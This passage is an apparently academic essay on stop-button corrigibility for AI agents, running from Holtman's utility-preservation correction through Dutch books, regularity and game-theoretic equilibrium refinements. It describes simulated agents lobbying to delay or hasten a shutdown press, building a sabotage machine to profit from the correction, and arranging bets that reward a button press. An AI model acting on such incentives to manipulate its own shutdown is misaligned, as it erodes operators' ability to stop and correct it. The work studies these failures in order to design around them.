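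We can also calculate N under the intervention do(no press), which needs no division. If we do this before the coin lands, N is 5, so the agent gets 10 on heads and 5 in compensation on tails. The arm is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5, which is still too high. We have to calculate the compensation after the coin lands. It is then 0 on tails, and the arm is worth 5.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) also calculates the correction at the moment of the press. The agent compares what it could earn from that state under its normal reward function with what it could earn under the post-press reward function. Neither calculation is conditional on whether there is a press, so neither divides by a probability that could be zero.

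To compare this with earlier corrections, Holtman simulated an agent that runs a car factory for 25 steps. In each step, it can build ten petrol cars, which are worth 2 each until people press a button to end petrol production and −2 each afterwards. It can also build ten electric cars, which are always worth 1 each. By default, people press the button after six steps, but the agent can build nine petrol cars instead of ten and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press.

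Holtman's version of Soares and colleagues' correction goes back to the step before the press and calculates what would have followed without one. The simulated agent predicts the future perfectly, so the probability of no press was already zero at that step, which left some values undefined. Holtman set those values to zero, and the agent lobbied to delay the press at all five levels of lobbying power in his results. He adds that no other constant would have worked either.

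He also tried removing both conditions, which made the correction the expected value of U_N minus that of U_S, starting from the action just before the press. The agent stopped lobbying at the two lowest levels, but at the three highest it lobbied for an earlier press. If its last action was to lobby, the nine petrol cars it built in that step count as 18 under the normal reward function and −18 under the other, so the correction includes an unearned bonus of 36. Because the agent values later rewards less, it lobbies to get the bonus sooner.

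In another simulation, the agent could gamble on building either 20 cars or none, using an arm that would press the button if the gamble failed. With Soares and colleagues' correction, the agent gambled even when its chance of winning was 0.3. With Holtman's, it gambled only when the chance was at least 0.5, enough for the gamble to average at least the usual ten cars. The agent still had no reason to avoid using the arm, so Holtman suggests making arms expensive to build.

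Holtman's correction also creates an opportunity for manipulation. The correction is larger if the imagined agent with the shutdown reward function does badly, so the real agent can gain by building a machine that would sabotage any agent with that function but leave the real agent alone. When Holtman made such a machine available, the agent built it and then lobbied for the button to be pressed earlier. He solves this by giving the imagined agent the same physical reward function as the real one and changing only how the calculation scores its results, so that the machine cannot distinguish the two agents.

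### Choosing the beliefs for a stop

If the designer has a reasonable estimate of how often signals come and why, the simplest method is to calculate the probabilities given a signal before setting the signal's own probability to zero. At the pumping station, this makes the probability of a crack 90%. After a signal, the agent behaves like an ordinary planner that has made the same preparations. If the designer kept the 1.1% figure instead, the agent would leave the pipe open at every stop, even though the pipe is cracked at nine stops out of ten.

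It is safer to put all the realistic causes of a signal in one layer, with their real odds, and keep later layers for causes that the designer is willing to have the agent ignore. Halpern describes each layer as a hypothesis that the agent adopts when it observes something its earlier hypotheses ruled out. Suppose one signal in ten comes from faulty wiring, but the designer puts signals from operators in the second layer and false signals from faulty wiring in the third. After a signal, the agent would be certain that an operator had sent it and would see no value in checking the wiring, which is the same mistake as neglecting the valve.

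Hammond shows that when several events have probability zero, their separate probabilities and independence are not enough to determine all the other probabilities, as they would be if the events had positive probability. Suppose the designer assigns probability zero to both the stop signal and a fire alarm, and treats them as independent. If the agent learns that exactly one of the two has occurred, its probability that this was the stop signal could be any number from 0 to 1.

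Infinitesimals solve this if the designer chooses their relative sizes. If the designer gives the stop signal probability 3ε and the fire alarm probability ε, an agent that learns exactly one of them has occurred will believe it is the stop signal with probability infinitesimally close to 3/4. The designer still has to know that stop signals are three times as common as fire alarms.

Brickhill and Horsten raise the worry that the values of a Popper function may be arbitrary. They partly address it by showing that every Popper function has almost the same values as some infinitesimal probability function. This makes the agent's beliefs coherent but doesn't make them accurate, and both figures for the cracked pipe meet this condition.

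Operators can at least check which beliefs a layered agent has before any signal comes by offering it a choice between two equal prizes. It receives one only if there is a signal and the pipe is cracked, and the other only if there is a signal and the pipe is sound. Both prizes are worth nothing under the first measure, so the agent uses the second to choose between them. An agent that uses 90% as the probability of a crack given a signal chooses the prize for a crack, and becomes indifferent if the operators make the other prize nine times as large. An agent that uses 1.1% chooses the prize for a sound pipe. An agent whose utility is constant whenever the signal arrives has no preference between the prizes, whatever it believes about the pipe.

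## Whether the plan survives bets

Operators can offer an agent small prizes to find out what it believes, but an adversary can use the same knowledge to take its money. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that an agent considers fair but that together leave it worse off whatever happens. Philosophers have long treated vulnerability to a Dutch book as a test of coherence. If someone can construct one against an agent, something seems to be wrong with the way the agent values its options.

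### Sure losses

Suppose an agent at the pumping station gives the signal a probability of 0.1 and "no signal" a probability of 0.8. It will sell, for 10, a ticket that pays 100 if the signal comes and, for 80, a ticket that pays 100 if it doesn't. The agent collects 90 and has to pay out 100, so it loses 10 whether or not the signal comes.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, betting prices that violate the axioms of probability always allow a guaranteed loss of this kind. In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved that prices that obey the axioms never allow one, at least with finitely many bets.

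The as-if planner gives the signal probability 0 and "no signal" probability 1, which obeys the axioms. We can also check directly that it is safe from a Dutch book on the signal. Suppose it buys x tickets that pay 1 if there is a signal, at a price of 0 each, and y tickets that pay 1 if there isn't, at a price of 1 each. (A negative number means that it sells.) Its net gain is

y − y = 0 if there is no signal, and

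x − y if there is one.

Whatever x and y are, the agent breaks even when no signal comes, so these bets can't make it lose in every case.

### Bets that can lose and cannot win

The same calculation reveals a weaker fault. If x is −1,000 and y is 0, the agent gives away, for nothing, a ticket that pays 1,000 if the signal comes. It loses 1,000 if the signal comes and breaks even otherwise, so giving the ticket away is weakly dominated by keeping it. The agent still considers the deal fair, because 0 × 1,000 = 0.

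In 1955, Abner Shimony proposed a standard, now called *strict coherence*, that rules out such deals. An agent is strictly coherent if it never considers fair a set of bets that could lose but could not win. Shimony called the standard "coherence" and Kemeny called it "strict fairness", according to *On Falling Short of Strict Coherence* (1968).

Flaminio, Hosni and Montagna, in *Strict Coherence on Many-Valued Events*, state the theorem that Shimony and Kemeny proved between them. For a finite collection of events, closed under "and", "or" and "not", an agent's prices are strictly coherent exactly when they are regular probabilities, which give zero only to contradictions. The proof is short in both directions:

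- If a possible event has probability zero, the agent will give away a ticket on it, as above.
- If every possible case has a positive probability, any set of bets at the agent's own prices has an expected value of zero. This is a weighted average of the payoffs in which every weight is positive, so if one payoff is negative, another must be positive.

For example, an agent that gives the signal probability 0.1 will sell the ticket for 100. It then gains 100 if the signal doesn't occur and loses 900 if it does, so its expected gain is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 900 = 0.

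Assigning the signal zero probability exposes the agent to a loss even if its designer bars it from betting on the signal itself. The online post *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* considers someone who is exactly as confident in one claim as in the conjunction of that claim and an unrelated one. Similarly, the as-if planner sets the same price for two tickets. The first pays 1,000 if the pipe is cracked, and the second pays 1,000 if the pipe is cracked and no signal comes. The planner will therefore sell the first and buy the second at that price. It loses 1,000 if the pipe is cracked and the signal comes, and otherwise breaks even.

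Regularity can also be derived without considering bets. Hammond derives expected utility without zero probabilities from conditions on rational planning in decision trees. One condition is a strict version of Savage's sure-thing principle. Roughly, under this version, improving an option's outcome in one possible state while changing nothing else makes the option better. An agent that met this condition would service the valve whenever servicing was free.

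Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, thinks that the betting argument for regularity wrongly assumes that an agent must consider a bet fair whenever its expected value is exactly zero. An agent can also take into account which outcomes are possible. Even an agent who gives a possible event zero credence can prefer receiving a ticket that pays if the event happens to giving it away, because the recipient might win and can't lose, while the giver might lose and can't win. The standard Dutch book argument still works without this assumption, because a bookmaker can make each bet slightly favourable to the agent and still guarantee that the agent loses overall.

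This seems a good answer, although it gives up the claim that expected utility alone can settle every choice. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, points out that the standard axioms of expected utility violate dominance when a possible state has probability zero. Layered beliefs would break the tie in the same way.

Easwaran's tie-breaker stops the agent from giving the ticket away, but the agent will still sell it for a penny. Regularity wouldn't prevent that sale either. Flaminio's *Three characterizations of strict coherence on infinite-valued events* shows that the strictly coherent prices are those in the interior of the set of coherent prices. For a single event, this means every price strictly between 0 and 1. An agent that gives the signal a probability of one in a billion is therefore strictly coherent, but it will also sell the ticket for a penny.

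### The case against regularity

Hájek's *Is Strict Coherence Coherent?* rejects the usual defences of regularity and argues that regularity conflicts with the Bayesian theory of rational action. His dart example is one of the standard counterexamples to regularity. In *Regular probability comparisons imply the Banach–Tarski paradox*, Pruss (2014) notes a second challenge from Hájek, that some events may have no probability at all.

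Defenders of regularity usually reply that the dart has an infinitesimal probability of hitting each point. *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* argues that such probabilities can't stay the same when we shift or rotate a set of outcomes. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin forever. Heads on every toss must be half as likely as heads on every toss from the second onward, because it also requires heads on the first toss. But the second event looks just like the first, except that it starts one toss later. If the physical laws are the same at both times, it is odd that the probabilities differ.

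Some counterexamples don't involve infinity. Tang's *Regularity Reformulated* discusses two from Hájek: you can be certain that you exist, although you might not have existed, and an omniscient being could be certain of every truth. Tang revises the principle to allow certainty about a claim only if it is impossible, a priori, to be certain of it and wrong. This lets people be certain that they exist, but still forbids them from being certain that no asteroid hit the Earth in 400 BCE, however good their evidence.

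None of this does much to help the as-if planner, because the signal, unlike a hit on one exact point, has a positive probability of 0.1. "No signal will come this shift" is the same kind of claim as the one about the asteroid, but it is much less likely to be true. Pruss (2021), in *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems*, adds that the most discussed cases, such as infinite coin tosses, don't come up in scientific practice. For the cases that do, he proposes choosing probabilities that keep "enough" regularity.

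Hájek's argument does answer the quick objection that giving any possible event zero probability must be irrational, so a critic has to explain what is wrong with this particular zero. The obvious complaint is that it ignores a known chance. Under David Lewis's *Principal Principle*, someone who knows that an event has a chance of 0.1 should, other things being equal, give it probability 0.1. Richard Pettigrew also has a betting argument for this principle, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that his bets guarantee only an expected loss, which it describes as less clearly irrational than a sure loss.

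### Two bets at the pumping station

Suppose the station owns a ticket, perhaps an insurance policy, that pays 1,000 if the signal comes, and someone offers the as-if planner 1 for it. The planner considers the ticket worthless, so it counts the sale as a gain of 1. But the ticket pays 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 on average, so selling it loses 99 on average. The agent still comes out ahead by 1 in nine shifts out of ten, so the sale is neither a Dutch book nor a breach of strict coherence.

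Letting the agent bet with the true probability while it still plans with zero, in order to prevent such losses, makes them worse. While planning the shift, the agent decides that the policy is useless and sells it for 1. Then, when betting, it values the same policy at 100 and buys it back for 99. The agent has the policy it started with but has lost 98, whether or not the signal comes. The other party can repeat these trades until the agent has no money left.

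An agent can't stay coherent just by using one probability for planning and another for betting, because many ordinary decisions are effectively bets. Servicing the valve, for example, loses the agent 1 if there is no signal and saves it 1,000 if there is one. An agent that plans as if the signal has probability zero but bets as if it has probability 0.1 could skip the service and then buy insurance against the signal for 99.

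| | No signal | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Service, no insurance | 100 | 0 |
| Skip, insurance for 99 | 101 − 99 = 2 | −1,000 + 1,000 − 99 = −99 |

If the agent had serviced the valve and bought nothing, it would have been better off by 98 without a signal and by 99 with one. It incurs this loss without anyone selling it the same thing twice.

To be safe from bets that exploit it, the agent has to use a single probability for everything that affects what it gains or loses. It can still tell its operators that the probability of a signal is 0.1, as long as nobody can trade with it at that figure.

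Some designs meet this condition automatically. For example, an agent whose utility is constant whenever the signal arrives places no value on the ticket in any setting, whatever it believes. Holtman's planner values the ticket at 100 and won't sell it for 1, but it also expects to keep pumping after a signal, so it could buy the insurance, skip the service and end up in the second row of the table.

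### A bet worth pressing the button for

Another example from Fallenstein, who devised the stock-trading example, shows that an agent may seek out a bad bet. An agent with the repaired design acts as though a random event on the wire will block any stop signal. It offers a businessperson a bet and promises to make sure that somebody presses its button. If the signal gets through, the agent will hand over everything it owns. If the wire blocks the signal, the businessperson will hand over everything they own, which is ten times as much.

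Let the agent's assets be worth W, and let the wire block one signal in a thousand. The agent expects to gain 10W. The true value of the bet is

0.001 × 10W − 0.999 × W = −0.989W.

In Fallenstein's version, the chance of a block is only one in 10¹⁰⁰, so the businessperson accepts the bet and the agent loses everything. The repair was supposed to leave the agent with no reason to cause a press, and it works as long as nobody will bet on the wire. A willing bettor gives the agent such a reason, because the agent expects to profit from its odd opinion about the wire only if somebody presses the button.

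A comment under Wentworth and Lorell's proposal raises a similar problem for an AI made of two subagents. The AI will bet heavily that the state of the button doesn't depend on whether a human presses it, and will lose money to anyone who knows better. The reply was that this might be tolerable, since people should expect an AI that accepts correction to be inefficient in some ways. It also suggested adding a subagent that doesn't care what the AI does and only tries to make money on the AI's internal betting market, using the unedited model of the world. Its trades should pull the AI's betting odds back toward the true ones.

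The reply left open whether this new subagent would give the AI a reason to influence the button. It might, because a subagent that has bought a ticket paying 1,000 if somebody presses the button would profit from a press. The designers would have to stop it from trying to cause one, while still letting its trades affect the odds. They would also have to make sure the AI didn't use the corrected odds for bets and the edited ones for plans, or it could lose 98 on the round trip described above.

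### Ignoring small probabilities

People also plan as if some possible events won't happen, and some philosophers defend this. Kosonen discusses a stranger who promises to use magic to provide a thousand quadrillion happy days in return for a little money. The promise is almost certainly false, but the reward is so large that an agent that maximises expected utility may have to pay. One way to avoid paying is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, attribute a view of this kind to the philosophers Smith and Monton.

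A rule of ignoring probabilities below some threshold doesn't justify ignoring a probability of 0.1, though it might justify ignoring the signal if signals were very rare. Even then the rule has problems, and the first is that its result depends on how outcomes are grouped. Suppose the threshold is one in a thousand, a shift lasts 480 minutes, and the signal is equally likely to come in any of them. As a single event, the signal has probability 0.1, so the agent has to take it into account. But the probability that it comes in any particular minute is only about one in 4,800. If the agent considers each minute separately, it ignores them all and skips the service. Kosonen calls this the problem of state individuation.

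Small risks also add up. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to multiply the years by ten in return for cutting the chance that the ticket works by 0.1%, and keeps repeating the offer. Each trade looks excellent, and someone who treats each 0.1% as nothing will take them all. After 50,000 trades, the chance of living another day is less than one in 10²¹. Beckstead and Thomas use the story to show that every theory must either sometimes refuse an enormous gain to avoid a tiny extra risk, sometimes give up a sure good for a tiny chance of a greater one, or deny that "better than" is transitive.

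Suppose the signal at the pumping station has a probability of one in 2,000 per shift, and a flood would lose the agent a million units. An agent that ignores any probability below one in 1,000 will skip servicing the valve on every shift. Over 2,000 shifts it gains at most 2,000 units, and the chance of at least one flood is 1 − (1,999/2,000)^2,000, or about 63%. If it had considered all the shifts together, it would have serviced the valve.

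Kosonen raises a further difficulty, *money pumps*, which are series of trades that leave an agent with a sure loss. A threshold can cause one. Suppose, for example, that the signal comes only in storms, half of all shifts are stormy, and the signal has a probability of 0.0015 in a storm. Its overall probability is then 0.00075, which is below the threshold. The agent owns a ticket that pays a million if the signal comes.

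1. Before the weather is known, someone asks for the ticket and 0.5 in cash, and promises to pay 2 if there is a storm. The agent ignores the signal, values the deal at 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 = 0.5, and accepts.
2. If there is no storm, the agent has lost 0.5.
3. If there is a storm, the signal is now above the threshold and the ticket is worth 1,500. The agent buys it back for 1,000, and has lost 998.5 overall.

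The agent could escape by sticking to a plan it made in advance, which is one of the responses Kosonen examines. The as-if planner doesn't need to do this, because it values the ticket at zero before and after the weather changes and so never buys it back.

Ignoring a specific event has an advantage over ignoring every event below a probability threshold. The as-if planner ignores the signal however we divide up the shift, and it gives the same answer for one shift as for 2,000. But unlike a threshold, the as-if assumption doesn't limit how likely the ignored event can be.

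### Incoherence or a price

Whether bad bets show that the agent is incoherent depends on what a Dutch book is supposed to reveal. Frank Ramsey introduced the idea in the 1920s, and many philosophers trace to him the view that the lost money is only a symptom of an inconsistency in how the agent values things. Brad Armendt calls this inconsistency a divided mind, because the agent gives the same option two different values.

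The agent that plans with 0 and bets with 0.1 fits this description, since it values one ticket at both 0 and 100. Anyone who knows its two prices can take 98 from it without knowing anything about stop signals. By contrast, a buyer who pays the consistent planner 1 for the ticket profits on average only because the signal is more likely than one in a thousand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same distinction between losses that follow from an agent's own attitudes and losses that depend on a bookmaker's better knowledge of the facts. By this standard, the consistent planner is coherent, even though it is badly wrong about the signal or doesn't care about it.

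By its own standards, Soares and colleagues' agent isn't even making a mistake if it skips the service and sells the ticket for 1. It expects a utility of 102 whether or not anyone presses the button, because the correction makes up for any utility it would lose from a press. But the station's owners lose 99 on average.

The other answer is to accept the bad bets, and the designers may be right to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several reasons why it can be rational to leave yourself open to a sure loss. You may never meet a clever bookmaker, you can refuse to bet, and something else of value may depend on the wager. Here, that other thing is an agent that won't resist being stopped. But in another comment under Wentworth and Lorell's post, a reader objected that this gives up part of the original goal, which was an agent that accepts shutdown without acting on false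 beliefs or taking bad bets. Soares and colleagues' agent has no false beliefs, but it makes the same choices as an agent that does, so it takes the bad bets too.

How much the agent loses depends partly on the operators. Suppose they never let it owe more than 50 if the signal comes. A consistent planner may sell every ticket it can for next to nothing, but it will lose at most 0.1 × 50 = 5 per shift on average. The same cap doesn't limit the losses of an agent with two probabilities. That agent accepts 0.05 for a ticket that pays 50, then buys the ticket back for 4.95. It now owes nothing, so it can repeat the trade. After a hundred rounds it has lost 490 without exceeding the limit.

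## Whether the plan survives other players

Operators and rivals decide when to send the signal, so unlike someone who buys a ticket on it, they affect how likely it is. They may also consider how the agent will respond before deciding. Game theory studies choices that depend on each other in this way. In a *Nash equilibrium*, each player's plan is a best reply to the other players' plans. A player who is certain what the others will do gives probability zero to all their other moves, and so plans as if those moves will never happen.

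Game theorists can't avoid this by requiring every possible move to have a positive probability, because that would rule out every Nash equilibrium in which the players don't randomise (Battigalli and Veronesi 1996, *A Note on Stochastic Independence without Savage-Null Events*). They have instead developed *refinements*, which are extra conditions on what players plan to do after a null event.

### The entry game

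In the standard example, a firm decides whether to enter a market. The incumbent sees whether the firm has entered, then either fights a price war or gives way. *The ideas of Reinhard Selten* (Moldovanu and Ockenfels, 2016) describes this example in words. Each cell below lists the entrant's payoff first.

| | Incumbent fights | Incumbent gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Enter | −1, −1 | 1, 1 |

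Suppose the entrant stays out and the incumbent plans to fight if the entrant comes in. The entrant can't gain by entering, because it would get −1 instead of 0. The incumbent can't gain by changing its plan either, because it assigns probability zero to entry. Planning to fight is worth 1 × 2 + 0 × (−1) = 2, and planning to give way is worth 1 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 2. The two plans therefore form a Nash equilibrium, although the incumbent would get 2 less by fighting than by giving way if the entrant did come in.

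The economist Reinhard Selten dismissed this equilibrium as implausible in 1965. Once the entrant is in the market, the incumbent will see that a price war hurts it too, and the entrant should expect this.

A bad plan for a null event can do harm even when the players want the same thing, as in a two-player game of Hammond's. In a pumping station version, an operator can let the station run, which is worth 1 to both the operator and the agent, or send a stop signal. After a signal, the agent can stop safely, worth 2 to both, or stop badly, worth 0 to both. If the agent plans to stop badly, the operator should never send the signal, and if the signal never comes, the agent loses nothing by having that plan. This is a Nash equilibrium in which the agent correctly expects no signal and both players get 1 instead of 2.

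### Planning for every subgame

Selten's remedy was *subgame perfection*, which requires the players' plans to form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those the players never reach. A subgame is a part of the game that starts at a point where everyone knows what has happened so far and that could be played as a game of its own.

We can find this equilibrium in the entry game by working backwards. After entry, the incumbent gets 1 by giving way and −1 by fighting, so it must plan to give way. The entrant then gets 1 by entering and 0 by staying out, so it enters. In the operator's game, the agent must plan to stop safely, so the operator sends the signal.

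This doesn't work if the responding player is unsure what has happened. For example, the entrant might enter prepared or unprepared, and the incumbent can't tell which. Selten (1974) acknowledged in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* that his earlier definition left difficulties with the unreached parts of a game.

| | Incumbent fights | Incumbent gives way |
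|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Enter prepared | −1, −1 | 1, 1 |
| Enter unprepared | −3, −1 | 0, 1 |

The incumbent doesn't know which kind of entry it is facing, so no subgame starts after entry. The only subgame is the whole game, which makes "stay out, fight if entered" subgame perfect again. Yet the incumbent would do better to give way than to fight, whichever kind of entry it faces.

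### Allowing for mistakes

Selten's new definition, known as *trembling-hand perfection*, assumes that players occasionally make mistakes. We can apply it in three steps:

1. Require every player to make every available move with at least some small probability.
2. Find the Nash equilibria of this altered game.
3. Let the small probabilities shrink to zero, and keep only the plans that these equilibria approach.

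Suppose the entrant means to stay out but enters by mistake with probability ε. Planning to fight is then worth 2(1 − ε) − ε = 2 − 3ε to the incumbent, and planning to give way is worth 2(1 − ε) + ε = 2 − ε. Giving way is better by 2ε, however small ε is, so the plan to fight is not part of a perfect equilibrium. The calculation is the same whether or not the entrant is prepared. Selten shows that every finite game in which players never forget what they knew or did has at least one perfect equilibrium.

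A player's best plan can depend on whose mistakes the player allows for. Suppose the agent can close a valve itself or leave the job to an operator. Closing it properly is never worse than leaving it to someone who might slip, but an agent that expects to slip more often than the operator will hand the job over. Blume and Meier (2019), in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, note that Selten's condition can therefore allow weakly dominated plans when players apply it to each move in a game tree. The condition never allows such plans when players choose whole plans at once. Quasi-perfect equilibrium avoids the problem because each player allows only for other people's future mistakes.

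Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, make the players' beliefs an explicit part of the equilibrium. In a *sequential equilibrium*, every player has a belief about how the game has gone so far at every point where they might have to move. Each decision must be the best for the rest of the game, given the player's belief at that point. The beliefs must also be *consistent*, meaning that they are the limit of beliefs calculated by the ordinary ratio formula in versions of the game where every move has a positive probability.

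To see what the second condition does, let us change one number in the last table, so that the incumbent gets 2 instead of −1 by fighting an unprepared entrant. Let m be the incumbent's probability that an entrant is unprepared. Fighting is worth 2m − (1 − m) = 3m − 1 and giving way is worth 1, so fighting is better if m is above 2/3. Suppose the entrant enters unprepared by mistake with probability ε and prepared with probability ε². Then

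m = ε / (ε + ε²) = 1 / (1 + ε),

which approaches 1 as ε shrinks. A belief of m = 1 is therefore consistent, and "stay out, fight if entered" is a sequential equilibrium. It is also trembling-hand perfect, because fighting is the best reply to these mistakes.

Consistency is more restrictive if the player who makes the mistake lacks information. At the pumping station, a pipe is cracked in one shift out of ten. Suppose the operators plan never to send a signal and can't see the pipe. They must then send one by mistake with the same probability ε whether the pipe is cracked or intact, so the agent's probability of a crack after a signal is 0.1ε / (0.1ε + 0.9ε) = 0.1. If the operators can see the pipe, they may make mistakes more often when it is cracked or more often when it is intact, so any probability from 0 to 1 is consistent.

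Consistency is a technical condition whose meaning is less clear than it may seem. *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality* (Kreps and Ramey, 1987) shows that some consistent beliefs do not fit any single conjecture about the other players' strategies, although Kreps and Wilson had claimed that all of them do.

### Making costly mistakes rarer

The incumbent can justify fighting only by believing that an unexpected entrant is probably unprepared. This belief seems odd, because if the incumbent fights, an unprepared entrant loses 3 and a prepared one loses only 1.

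Myerson's *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept* (1978) introduced *proper equilibrium*, in which players make worse mistakes far less often. If one move is worse than another for the player making it, its probability can be at most ε times as large, where ε approaches zero. In the changed entry game, m can then be at most ε / (1 + ε), which also approaches zero, so the incumbent gives way and the entrant comes in prepared. Myerson also shows that proper equilibria always exist and that each of them is perfect.

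*Fall back proper equilibrium* (2017) objects that this definition doesn't justify the idea that severe mistakes are much rarer than milder ones. The objection applies well to stop buttons. Operators may take more care with a button if pressing it has serious consequences, but someone who leans on it by accident hasn't thought about those consequences.

Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991), in *Lexicographic Probabilities and Equilibrium Refinements*, replace mistakes with the layered beliefs described earlier, which here concern what the other players will do. For games with two players, they prove that the equilibria correspond to these conditions:

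| Equilibrium | Condition on the players' layered beliefs |
|---|---|
| Nash | The first layer matches how the other player actually plays, and gives positive probability only to moves that are best for that player |
| Perfect | In addition, every move has positive probability in some layer |
| Proper | In addition, if one move is better than another for the other player, it first appears in an earlier layer |

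*Respect for Public Preferences and Iterated Backward Inference* (Schulte, 2003) illustrates the last condition with someone who can choose $300, $200 or $100. We expect this person to take $300, but if we learn that they took less, we should be certain they took $200.

With more than two players, perfect and proper equilibrium both also require that any two players hold the same beliefs about a third, and that each player treat the others' moves as independent in a strong sense that covers even the unlikely layers.

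In the original entry game, the entrant stays out in the incumbent's first layer, and both plans are worth 2. In the second layer the entrant comes in, so the tie breaks in favor of giving way. Blume and colleagues explain that players in a sequential equilibrium instead use their later layers only after the first has turned out to be wrong. An agent like that would have no reason to service the valve before the signal came, even if servicing it were free.

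### Reading an unexpected move

A player who sees an unexpected move can treat it as a mistake, or can use *forward induction* and ask what the other player could have hoped to gain by it. *Structural Rationality in Dynamic Games* (Siniscalchi, 2022) uses a game in which Ann can stay out or go in. If she goes in, she and Bob each choose B or S without seeing the other's choice. Ann's payoff is listed first.

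| | Bob chooses B | Bob chooses S |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stays out | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Ann goes in and chooses B | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ann goes in and chooses S | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

In one equilibrium, Ann stays out because she expects that both of them would choose S if she went in. This equilibrium is subgame perfect, because neither would gain by being the only one to switch from S. It is also proper. If Bob is going to choose S, going in leaves Ann worse off than if she had stayed out, by 1 if she then chooses S and by 2 if she chooses B. Bob should therefore treat the first mistake as far more likely, which makes S his best reply.

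But if Ann does go in, she has given up a certain payoff of 2. She can get at most 1 by choosing S, so she must be planning to choose B, hoping to get 3. Bob should therefore choose B as well. If Ann expects him to work this out, she goes in, and they both choose B.

The two ways of explaining a surprise would make the pumping station's agent act differently. Suppose the agent has assumed that operators never send a signal, and one arrives. If it treats the signal as a slip by someone who can't see the pipe, the probability of a crack stays at 10%. Leaving the pipe open then loses 0.1 × 200 = 20 on average and closing it off loses 50, so the agent leaves it open. If it uses forward induction instead, it reasons that an operator has nothing to gain by stopping a station with a sound pipe, so it becomes certain of a crack and closes the pipe off.

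The true probability of a crack after a signal is 90%, so forward induction leads to the better choice here. But if most signals came from faulty wiring, treating the signal as an accident would be better. The designer has to know how the operators and the wiring behave, and can't learn this from the refinements.

### Surprises that the agent doesn't rank

A layered list requires the designer to decide which surprises are more likely than others. Siniscalchi's *structural rationality* avoids some of these decisions. It starts from the player's beliefs at each point where the player might have to move. A *perturbation* is a sequence of probability measures that give every such point a positive probability and approach the player's beliefs there. A plan is structurally rational if it has the highest expected payoff at every step of at least one perturbation.

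In the entry game, every perturbation gives entry positive probability, so only giving way is structurally rational. Every plan in a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium is structurally rational, but a structurally rational plan need not be part of such an equilibrium, because structural rationality allows several theories of how surprises come about.

Siniscalchi's *Foundations for Structural Preferences* (2020) gives an example in which Apple is deciding whether to invest in foldable screens. Apple is certain that no competitor will make a foldable phone. If Samsung does make one, Apple will be certain that no foldable tablet will follow.

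| | No competitor | Samsung: phone only | Samsung: phone and tablet | Huawei: phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | −2 | −5 | −1 |
| Invest only if Samsung succeeds | 0 | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| Invest now | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first two plans tie if there is no competitor. If Samsung makes a phone, doing nothing is better, because Apple expects no tablet. The tablet would be a second surprise, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

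Now suppose the second plan would also do slightly better than −1 against Huawei. The comparison then depends on whether Huawei's success is more or less surprising than Samsung's. Any single layered list has to specify this, but Apple's beliefs leave it open. Structural preferences rank one plan above another only if every layered list that fits the beliefs does so, so these two plans are unranked.

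Apple rejects investing now because it loses 1 in the case Apple expects, even though it does better than either alternative in every surprise. The as-if planner skips servicing the valve for the same reason.

Structural rationality can help operators find out what an agent plans to do after a signal without sending that signal. A bet that is void unless the event occurs doesn't work on a player who follows ordinary expected utility and gives the event probability zero, because that player doesn't care how it bets. Siniscalchi instead has all the players report their complete plans and place their bets at the start. The experimenter picks one player at random to play the game and carries out the other players' reported plans. The chosen player has equal chances of being paid for the result of the game, for the bet, or for playing as reported. Siniscalchi proves that structurally rational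 players report their plans accurately and bet according to their beliefs, even about moves they don't expect.

The alternative is to make the unexpected event happen occasionally, as in a drill, but this may change what people can infer from it. If an experimenter sometimes forces Ann to go in, Bob can no longer conclude that she is hoping for 3. If operators send signals at random as a test, a signal is weaker evidence of a cracked pipe.

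### Assuming the other player has a good reason

*Prudent rationalizability* combines caution about surprises with forward induction. Heifetz and colleagues introduced it in 2021 as a way of eliminating plans. De Vito (2025), in *Prudent Rationalizability and the Best Rationalization Principle*, shows how to define it by restricting the players' beliefs instead, using infinitesimal probabilities:

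1. Keep a plan only if it is the best at every point in the game under some belief that gives every possible plan of the other players a positive probability.
2. Now require each player to believe that any plan the others kept in the first step is infinitely more likely than all the plans they eliminated. The player must go on believing this until the others do something that no remaining plan allows.
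3. Repeat this with the plans that are left, while keeping all the earlier requirements.

Because the earlier requirements still apply, a surprised player attributes to the others the most sophisticated reasoning that fits their moves. If those moves are incompatible with three rounds of reasoning, for example, the player assumes two rounds where possible. De Vito calls this the *best rationalization principle*, a term from earlier work by Battigalli.

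He proves that each round leaves the same plans as a round of deleting every weakly dominated plan (Theorem 1), so we can find the result without calculating beliefs. In the entry game, we delete fighting in the first round and staying out in the second. In Ann and Bob's game, we first delete Ann's plan of going in and choosing S, because staying out always gives her more. If Ann goes in, she now chooses B, so Bob gets 1 from B and 0 from S, which makes his S weakly dominated. After we delete it in the second round, Ann gets 3 by going in and 2 by staying out, so she goes in.

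It seems risky to build this principle into a machine that people supervise, because operators are sometimes confused or careless. An agent that always looks for the cleverest explanation of a stop signal may credit the operator with a reason they didn't have, and act on it.

### When the event has a real chance

A designer who has given the signal probability zero can use these refinements to make the agent respond sensibly if the signal arrives. But the refinements don't get the valve serviced, because a vanishingly small chance of a signal can't outweigh the one-unit loss from servicing.

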